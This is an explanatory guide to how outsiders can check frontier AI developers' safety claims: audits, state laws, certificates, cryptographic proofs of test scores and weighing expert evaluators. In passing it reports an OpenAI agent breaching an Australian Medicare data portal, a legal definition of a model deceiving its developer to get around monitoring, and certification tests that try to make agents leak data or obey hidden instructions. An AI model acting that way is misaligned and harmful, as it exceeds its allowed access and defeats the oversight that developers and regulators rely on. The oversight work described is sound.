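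Another remedy is to translate each promise into controls, which are specific actions that an auditor can mark as done or not done. A safety case is a company's structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, and Homewood and colleagues give five example controls for keeping it accurate after release. These include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after each release. An accountant can check all five. But a company could complete them and still have an outdated safety case, because holding a meeting does not guarantee that anyone notices a problem. The company may also design the controls itself, and it has a reason to choose easy ones. The audit report should therefore print the original promise beside the controls so that readers can judge how well they match.

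A company can also avoid a bad audit by changing its framework first. If it deletes a promise in May, a release in June can comply fully with the new version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's rule that a developer must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days. For up to a month, the version on the website may therefore not be the one the company is following. An auditor needs to establish which version was in force on the date of each release, test the release against that version, and list the promises that were removed during the year. An auditor who tests every release against the latest version could report full compliance even if the company broke a promise before deleting it.

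### The proposal for third-party reviews

Homewood's May 2025 paper, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out the most detailed plan so far for outside reviews of whether developers follow their own frameworks. It divides the design of a review into six choices and offers three packages of options. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper was published.

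| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in each subject |
| Evidence | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, and staff interviews | All four groups of sources |
| Standard | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
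| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a failure | No delay | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | As needed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of reviewer on five criteria and found none that was strong on all of them. They rated the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) high on risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling sensitive information, but low on knowledge of AI. They rated evaluation firms such as METR high on knowledge of AI but low on compliance reviews. The obvious answer is to pair the two kinds of firm, though this can make it unclear who is responsible for the conclusion.

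The packages differ so much that "we commissioned a third-party review" means very little by itself. Under the minimalist package, a firm with little knowledge of AI could compare some organisation charts and minutes with loosely worded promises, and the public would see only an announcement. An insurer who hears of a review should ask which evidence the reviewer saw and whether anything would have happened if the company had failed the review.

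Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could leak or misuse the sensitive material they see. Their paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by supervising reviewers in a secure room and logging which files they open. Reviews also take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. Some of that work is the same however narrow the review, so the burden is heavier for small developers.

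A review can also reach the wrong answer. Wrongly passing a company makes everyone who relies on the review too confident, while wrongly failing it exposes the company to undeserved criticism. Reviewers have a reason to err towards passing because they want to keep large clients. Researchers have also studied this pressure in experiments on who pays the auditor. Homewood and colleagues advise against hiring a reviewer that also sells the company consulting or model evaluations, though this would rule out some of the few firms that know the technology best.

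### Auditors inside the company

Large companies in other industries also employ internal auditors, who examine risk management and controls and report directly to the board so that the managers they examine cannot suppress their findings. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) was an early argument for such teams at AI developers, and Gomez and colleagues worked out how one could operate.

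Audits can take place at three levels. Governance audits check whether the right people made decisions with the right information. System audits cover the controls around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Model audits examine dangerous capabilities and the filters meant to block harmful outputs. Governance and system audits mostly use skills that existing auditors have, and their findings stay valid for longer. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need specialists who are scarce, and new methods of attack can quickly make the results obsolete.

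The main advantage of an internal team is that it can work inside the company's secure systems and follow up on whether managers fixed a problem. Outsiders are less likely to believe its conclusions, so Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The evidence can still be weaker if those specialists have to rely on what the company tells them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

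Audits are also hard to schedule around model releases. Companies commonly audit their high-risk areas once a year, but a frontier developer may have released three more models by the next audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability, but these provide only limited assurance. Their sample plan allots 100 days to auditing a single set of cybersecurity evaluations, so doing the same for every dangerous capability before every release looks unrealistic.

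An internal audit team may be the most useful check for a board member, because the board can tell the team what to examine and see its full findings. Insurers and journalists normally don't see what the team was asked to examine or what it found.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois will require any developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

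The enrolled text, the version that both chambers passed, limits this audit to "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, though law firms have summarised the audit's scope in different ways. Section 10 requires the developer to publish a framework and comply with it, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. The auditor would still check the company's own procedures for responding to incidents, because the framework has to describe them.

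The audit's scope is still wide, because complying with the framework includes doing everything the company promised in it. But the auditor does not have to say whether the framework was strict enough or whether the model was safe.

The Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not expressly forbid the auditor from selling the developer other services, and a court might have to decide whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

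The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", including the full versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding. The text gives no express right to interview staff or query a model, though an auditor could argue that generally accepted standards require interviews.

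In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. As in California, the developer must normally explain its redactions. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

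A reader of the published report should look first at the methods and the redactions. An auditor could write "substantially complied" after a thorough examination or after a few interviews and a reading of the company's policies, and the auditor also decides which failures are "material" enough to mention. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, so it has good reason to argue with the auditor about what counts as material.

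### What the White House accord asks of auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord will need auditors much sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company sets up internal controls over its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement. The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

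The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring the external auditor and a commitment to have minimum standards for the internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Companies could therefore hire their auditors before settling what the auditors will check. An auditor hired early can warn a company that a standard is too vague to test, but an auditor that helps write the standard will later be assessing its own work.

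The auditors' job is also unclear. According to Mascellino, they will assess whether the controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) says they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the White House's December statement says they will monitor model safety. An accounting firm with some technical help could do the first job, but the other two are mainly work for specialists with access to the models.

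Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and customers could mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement. Her firm would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but she is right that the accord leaves these matters undefined. A journalist can confirm in January that each company has hired an assessor. To judge whether the assessment is rigorous and independent, the journalist would have to ask about the contract's scope, the assessor's other business with the company and the standard the assessor is applying.

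Some lawmakers want a public authority to approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. There is also a plan for such organisations in Virginia.

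### Europe's audits of large platforms

The closest working precedent is Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether a platform met its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing risks to society. Homewood and colleagues cite the Big Four accounting firms' work on these audits as relevant experience. In the first round, published in late 2024, EY audited Meta and Google, and KPMG audited TikTok, but X chose FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four.

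The European rules are stricter than those in Illinois in two useful ways. Platforms must answer auditors' questions and give them access to premises as well as data. Auditors must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months after it.

The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something or reach an opinion on it, the report must explain why. Readers should read these explanations before the overall opinion, since a duty the auditor did not judge has not passed. After any opinion other than a positive one, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead.

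Much of the difficulty comes from how the duties are worded. An auditor can readily confirm that a platform published a report on time. But the Act also requires measures against social risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and an auditor has to choose a benchmark to judge that. If the benchmark comes from the platform's own policies, a positive opinion may mean only that the platform did what it had decided to do. AI auditors will face the same difficulty with frameworks in which developers promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

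### Checking when a company reported an incident

Some procedures take little interpretation to check. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. A non-expert can work out from these dates that at least two months passed between the breach and the warning, without knowing how the agent got in.

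To decide whether a company reported an incident late, a checker needs the deadline, the date the company learned of the incident, and the date it told the authorities. The date it told the authorities is easy to confirm because they have their own copy of the message. The date it learned of the incident is usually in the company's records, such as an automatic alert, a message between engineers or a complaint from the victim. The company also has the most reason to claim that this date was later than it was. An auditor should therefore look for the earliest sign that anyone on the staff knew, rather than rely on the date when managers opened a formal investigation.

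The Illinois Act, for example, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Suppose an engineer at the maker of Tern, the invented model, confirms an incident without such a risk at 9 a.m. on a Monday. A report at noon on Thursday would be three hours late, which a clerk could establish by comparing the two timestamps.

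It takes more careful reading to tell whether the deadline applies. The Act counts an incident as critical if, for example, someone dies or is injured because the developer lost control of a model, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach of a health-data portal that injured nobody would probably fall outside the definition unless it involved that kind of deception. So the Medicare delay might not have broken a rule of this kind, even though anyone could measure it. A specialist would have to examine what the agent did to decide whether deception took place.

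## What signed statements, certificates and cryptographic proofs establish

Without access to a developer's records, insurers, buyers and journalists have to rely on an executive's signed statement, an accountant's report or a certificate. Researchers have also built systems that confirm a test result with sealed hardware or a mathematical proof.

### The company's own signature

Suppose the chief safety officer at the company that makes Tern, the invented model, signs this statement: "Staff completed every test in our safety framework before Tern's release on 14 June 2026." The system card could contain the same sentence unsigned. The signature identifies a person whom a board or court can question, and its date shows when the company made the claim. The officer may also be personally liable if the statement is false.

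The liability for a false signed statement depends on the law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing it to be false faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. California's SB 53 is milder because its penalties apply to the developer rather than to individual executives, and it exempts some false statements made in good faith.

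A signature adds no evidence. The officer who signs may have read the test logs or relied on a colleague's email, and the signature looks the same in both cases. If the statement begins "To the best of my knowledge", an officer who never asked can sign it honestly. A board member should therefore ask what the officer checked before signing and who else in the company confirmed it.

Signed statements are most useful for claims about procedure, because an officer who makes the effort can find out whether a test took place. An officer who signs a claim about a model's capabilities is reporting a belief, which may be wrong even if it is sincere.

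### Three kinds of accountant's report

A company's written statement gives outsiders something definite to examine. Accountants who examine statements about matters other than past financial results usually follow one of two international standards. Under ISAE 3000, they give either "reasonable" or "limited" assurance. Under ISRS 4400, they carry out agreed-upon procedures and report their findings without giving an opinion.

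For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion. This is a high level of assurance, but the standard, ISAE 3000, does not define it as a percentage. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, often mainly asking questions and looking for figures that seem odd, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The standard requires only that limited assurance raise readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, so the amount of work behind two limited-assurance reports can differ greatly.

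In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks. The accountant carries them out and reports the result of each, and readers draw their own conclusions. ISRS 4400 does not itself require the accountant to be independent of the client, so readers should check the report's statement on independence.

American accountants call the two levels of assurance an "examination" and a "review". The AICPA, the professional body that writes the American rules, wants to bring them closer to a recent international standard. RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* describes the proposed changes, which would take effect in June 2029.

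To see how the three forms differ, suppose Tern's developer states, "From January to June 2026, our staff reviewed high-severity misuse alerts within 24 hours."

| Form | What the accountant might write |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company's statement is materially wrong." |
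| Agreed-upon procedures | "We picked 60 of the 2,140 high-severity alerts in the log at random and compared the time of each alert with the time a reviewer opened it. Reviewers opened 58 within 24 hours and one after 31 hours. The log shows no review of the remaining alert." |

All three reports could describe the same six months. An accountant who found two exceptions in 60 alerts might judge them immaterial and give a favourable opinion, and a reader of that opinion might never learn about them. An insurer with the list of findings can calculate that, with two exceptions in 60 random cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, or roughly 200 late or missing reviews in half a year.

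The list of findings has its own weakness, because the client helps choose the checks. In this example, nobody checked whether the log contained every alert, and a company that knew some were missing would have good reason to leave that check out. The opinion is better in this respect, because an accountant giving reasonable assurance has to decide what evidence is sufficient. None of the three reports covers whether the monitoring system detects misuse.

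Accountants already sell agreed-upon procedures for AI. *AI Accuracy*, by Sensiba, an audit firm that offers them, argues that traditional compliance reports focus on IT controls and data protection and were not designed to validate an AI system's accuracy or look for bias. Agreed-upon procedures suit claims about test results well, because an accountant can recalculate a score and report it without judging the test.

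### How readers understand the reports

Researchers have studied misunderstandings of this kind in financial auditing for decades. They use the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. In a 1993 study of New Zealand, Brenda Porter attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to duties that people could reasonably expect but that the standards did not impose, and 16% to auditors whose work seemed to fall short of the standards. On her figures, correcting unreasonable expectations would close only about a third of the gap.

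Explanations may not correct those mistakes. In 2012, Gold, Gronewold and Pott published an experiment with German auditors, financial analysts and students. Some participants read an audit report that explained the responsibilities of auditors and managers, while others read only the opinion. The explanations did not narrow the gap in views about auditors' responsibilities.

Both studies concern financial audits. Readers have had far less time to get used to reports on AI, so they probably misunderstand them at least as often. An accountant who adds a paragraph of caveats to a report on Tern should not assume that buyers will read the conclusion more cautiously. It would be safer to put the limits in the conclusion itself, for example by writing "we did not test the model" in the same sentence as the opinion.

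### Certificates that AI companies hold

A buyer is more likely to see a standard named on a company's website than to see a full report. Three standards appear often.

| | What the assessor examines | Period | Does anyone test a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI, including responsibilities and risk assessments | Normally a three-year certificate with yearly audits | No |
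| SOC 2 | Controls over a service, such as those protecting customers' data | One date (Type 1) or a period of months (Type 2) | No |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on an AI agent, plus attempts to make it fail | A yearly audit, with technical tests every quarter | Yes, as part of a particular agent |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To certify an organisation, auditors look at who is responsible for AI, how staff assess risks and how they correct problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A certified developer could still release a dangerous model if it had followed an acceptable process for assessing the danger.

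SOC 2 is an accountant's report under the AICPA's rules, although sellers often call it a certification. A Type 1 report covers whether controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly between three and twelve months, so it is more useful to a buyer.

A developer's SOC 2 report may have some bearing on one frontier risk, the theft of model weights, but only if it covers the systems that hold the weights. A report on the service that stores customers' conversations could leave out the research computers. Readers may have trouble finding out what a report covers, because companies usually share these reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, and a journalist often sees only the SOC 2 badge. The AICPA is taking comments until mid-January on changes to the criteria behind SOC 2, according to its magazine,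 the Journal of Accountancy.

The newest of the three, AIUC-1, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as email or a database. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and reliability.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, gives an independent account of the certification's strengths and weaknesses. Zeltser explains that AIUC carries out the technical tests while an outside audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the tests include attempts to make the agent leak data, misuse its tools, invent facts or obey instructions hidden in the material it reads.

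The accounting firm KPMG told CFO Dive that one of its agents had gone through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. That result is better evidence about the agent than a review of policies would be, but it is much weaker evidence about the model inside the agent, because KPMG's own filters and limits on tools may have blocked requests that the model would otherwise have answered.

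Zeltser is concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's list of steps, AIUC also helps the customer fix gaps before it runs the tests. AIUC's founders reply that claims on certified agents would cost the company money, so it has a reason to test them properly. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much insurance AIUC sells and how much of the loss it bears itself. It also does little for people whose losses the policy would not cover.

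On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to Desai, whose firm became AIUC-1's first authorised auditor in February, it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests. The Journal of Accountancy describes the offering as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

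The joint offering should help a procurement officer buying an agent, because one package would cover both the seller's data security and the agent's behaviour under attack. It is less useful for judging a frontier developer's main safety claims. A company buying a customer-service agent mostly worries about leaks, errors and lawsuits, not about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Zeltser also notes that in two of the standard's areas, Safety and Society, a company can meet requirements with documents alone.

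### Four checks on a certificate

People without technical training can check a certificate's scope, date, issuer and accreditation. The scope is usually the most informative of these. Suppose a seller offers a coding agent that runs on Tern 3 and shows an AIUC-1 certificate for "TernDesk, a customer-service agent, running on Tern 2". The certificate may be genuine, but it covers a different product and an older model. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. He advises buyers to be wary of a scope that says only "the agent".

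The date of an assessment shows whether it came before or after the release of the version on sale. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the reader needs the last day of the period covered, because a report that arrives in December may cover controls only up to June. For AIUC-1, the buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

A buyer can check who issued a certificate or report by asking the firm named on it for confirmation. Contact details from the firm's own website or a public register are safer to use than those on the document.

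Accreditation means that another body has judged the assessor competent. For ISO/IEC 42001, national accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and ISO/IEC (2025) published requirements for those certifiers that cover conflicts of interest and auditors' knowledge of AI. For SOC 2, a buyer can check that the firm is licensed to practise accountancy. For AIUC-1, AIUC accredits the auditors itself, so a buyer learns less from checking their accreditation. Accreditation can also be provisional. Sensiba announced provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 while the observed audit needed for full accreditation was still under way.

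An assessor who signs without doing the work can produce a report that passes all four checks. In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower, deepdelver, made such allegations about Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the claims that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, a security standard, and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Deepdelver's *Delve* also alleges that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. Delve has denied the allegations and says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports.

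The allegations remain unproven, but the pressure behind them is more widely acknowledged. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, reports that technology vendors' promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports have raised concerns about credibility. IANS adds that companies that relied on flawed certificates could themselves face legal consequences. A buyer with a lot at stake should therefore read the auditor's descriptions of individual tests. If nothing in them is specific to the seller's systems, the buyer can call the auditor and ask who did the testing and what they looked at.

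### How a cryptographic proof works

Cryptography can confirm a result claim without relying on an assessor's honesty. Suppose Tern's developer will not share the model, and the owner of the virology test will not share the questions because the developer could train Tern on them. An outsider still wants to know whether Tern answered 41 of the 100 questions correctly.

Both parties can start by publishing a fingerprint of each file they are keeping secret. The fingerprint is a short string of characters, computed from a file of any size by a public formula called a hash function. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The fingerprint therefore identifies the file without revealing its contents.

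*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step process that combines fingerprints with sealed hardware. Sealed hardware is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the company running the machine should be unable to look inside or interfere.

1. The sealed hardware starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It signs a record of that software with a secret key that belongs to the manufacturer's system.
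2. The developer and the auditor each check the record. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and marking program.
3. The hardware computes the fingerprints, runs the test and calculates the score.
4. It signs a second record that links the fingerprints to the score, and publishes this record in a public log.
5. Anyone can run a program that checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones the developer and the auditor have published.

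The last step takes no knowledge of machine learning. A journalist who can install a program can do it, but has to trust whoever wrote the program.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of sealed hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer to a given question, and the secret is the model's weights. Software first translates every operation in the model into equations. The developer then uses the weights to produce a short file proving that all the equations hold. This file is a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check. There is no practical way to produce a file that passes the check if the claim is false.

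### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues' method was far too slow for frontier models. The largest language model they tried had 250,000 parameters, whereas frontier models have many billions. Producing a proof took about 46 minutes, and checking it took 2.69 seconds. Each token, which is a word or part of a word, needed its own proof, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 32 days of computing, though many machines could share the work.

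Later methods are much faster. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang introduced zkLLM, which could produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is still much longer than a model takes to answer.

Sealed hardware is cheaper. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Processing 100,000 tokens on sealed hardware still cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a graphics chip and leaves out the cost of the sealing. The sealed system handled 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the graphics chip. If Tern were that small and wrote 1,000 tokens for each of the 100 virology questions, the sealed test would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes.

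A few dollars and a night of computing would be a trivial expense for a test that a developer runs once before a release. The size of the model is a harder problem. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics chip. The hardware can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two have the same abilities. A compressed model could do poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge that the full model would do well on. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics chips with built-in sealing to handle larger models at about five times the normal cost, but models that need several chips would still be difficult to test this way.

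Users of this system also have to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware. Researchers have found ways to attack sealed hardware from several makers. Running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers would let readers choose which signature to believe, but it would also give thieves more chances to steal the model, because one flawed system would be enough to leak it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

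A valid proof that Tern scored 41 on the virology test doesn't make the test any more informative. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the auditor's program asked each question once, with no tools and a poor prompt, the proof would correctly confirm a score well below what Tern could achieve.

The developer can also choose which results to prove. It could run twenty tests in private, find the three on which Tern looks safest, and repeat only those in sealed hardware. Every record in the public log would be genuine. An outside party could prevent this by setting the list of tests in advance and treating a missing record as a failure.

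A proof of the test result shows only that a model with a certain fingerprint exists and got that score. It doesn't show which model customers are using. South and colleagues point out that a provider may be tempted to serve a different model from the one it advertised, for instance because the advertised model costs more to run. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the model in sealed hardware for customers as well. The hardware loads only a model with the right fingerprint, and each answer comes with a signed record. But the provider would then pay the extra cost on every answer.

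South and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation, in which customers challenge the provider to prove that the tested model produced a particular answer. As with audit samples, 59 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching a provider that secretly used another model for 5% of its answers. The provider must not know which answers customers will challenge, or it could use the tested model for those and the other model for the rest.

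Even a matching fingerprint covers only the files used to compute it. The fingerprints in both systems identify the model, but a product also has standing instructions, filters that block harmful requests, and tools such as a web browser. If Tern's developer removed a filter a week after the test, the product would become more dangerous but the model's fingerprint would stay the same. If the developer instead retrained Tern slightly to fix a minor fault, the fingerprint would change completely, and the old proof would no longer apply even if the model behaved almost exactly as before.

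## Relying on outside experts and AI assistants

Even after a proof has confirmed a test score, someone has to interpret it. An insurer who can't tell whether 41 out of 100 on a virology test is alarming will normally ask an expert, but will also find it hard to judge whether that expert is reliable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who hears two apparent experts disagree and has to decide which one to believe without becoming an expert.

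### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman thought a novice could judge experts by their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful for trying out these criteria because METR has publicly explained its reasoning and disagreed with the company.

Non-experts usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but they can see whether one expert answers another's objections. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the argument relied on a small internal survey, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, a mistake anyone can understand. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it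 fully. Non-experts can follow this objection but can't easily judge how strong it is.

METR judged Anthropic's argument inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. A board member who heard only that METR agreed would not know about its criticism of the argument.

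Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views separately. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each of three evaluators would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so all three raise them to 64 to 1. If the second and third evaluators only repeat what the first one said, their endorsements add no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

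METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to find independent agreement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic's own staff had reached a similar figure. But both estimates relied on the company's internal data, so an error in that data could have skewed both.

Credentials help less here than in medicine, because no authority licenses evaluators of frontier models. Goldman also counted appraisals by other experts as evidence of expertise, and a novice can find some of these. For example, METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK AI Security Institute. Those bodies presumably think METR is competent, but they have not necessarily checked any particular report.

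METR's interests are easier to examine. It is funded by donations, but AI companies give it model access and free tokens. An evaluator that depends on access has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company doesn't pay it. Evaluators can also be biased against the company, since people who choose to study catastrophic risks may be inclined to find them.

Goldman considered track records especially useful because a claim that a novice can't assess today may become easy to check later, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. That counts slightly against the team's forecasting, but METR published a finding that contradicted its expectations, which is some evidence of honesty.

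Track records are much weaker evidence for claims that a disaster is unlikely. Suppose an evaluator declares ten models low-risk and no catastrophe follows. The probability of that outcome was 99% if each model's true chance of causing a catastrophe was 0.1%, and still about 60% if it was 5%. The clean record therefore raises the odds that the risk was 0.1% rather than 5% by a factor of only about 1.65.

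### How auditors rely on a specialist

Accountants often need an expert in another field, for example to value a pension scheme or a mineral deposit. The international standard ISA 620 turns part of Goldman's problem into a procedure for them. Suppose an accountant auditing the maker of Tern, the invented model, hires an evaluation specialist to assess its virology test. Following ISA 620, the accountant would take these steps:

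1. Assess whether the specialist has the competence, time and objectivity for the job, and ask about any interests or relationships that could affect their judgement.
2. Learn enough about the field to define the work and judge whether it is adequate.
3. Agree with the specialist on the scope, each person's role, the form of the report and confidentiality, in writing where appropriate.
4. Evaluate whether the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether the important assumptions and methods make sense, and whether the source data are complete and accurate.
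5. Ask for more work, or do some, if the result is inadequate.

The accountant remains solely responsible for the audit opinion even when relying on a specialist. ISA 620 applies to audits of financial statements, but ISAE 3000, the standard for other kinds of assurance, has similar requirements.

As in a compliance audit, the accountant is well placed to check the source data but not the choice of test. The accountant can ask a second specialist to criticise the first one's method. This brings back Goldman's problem, but it at least gives the accountant objections to compare.

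Auditing standards also distinguish an expert the auditor hires from one the company's management hires. An evaluator that a developer invites resembles management's expert, even if it accepts no fee. An accountant who wants to rely on the evaluator's report should therefore ask who chose the evaluator and who decided what question it would answer.

### Facts to look for in an evaluator's report

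A reader can learn a lot about an evaluation before trying to understand its findings. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the working arrangements behind METR's November assessment, and the report itself describes its redactions at the start.

| What to look for | METR's November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|
| Access | Internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and about 15 staff interviews |
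| Time | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplied free tokens |
| Control over publication | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |
| Limits | The main estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss |

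The staffing comes to about half a year of one person's work, whereas the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week before its release. More time and access make evaluators less likely to miss something, but don't guarantee that they asked the right question.

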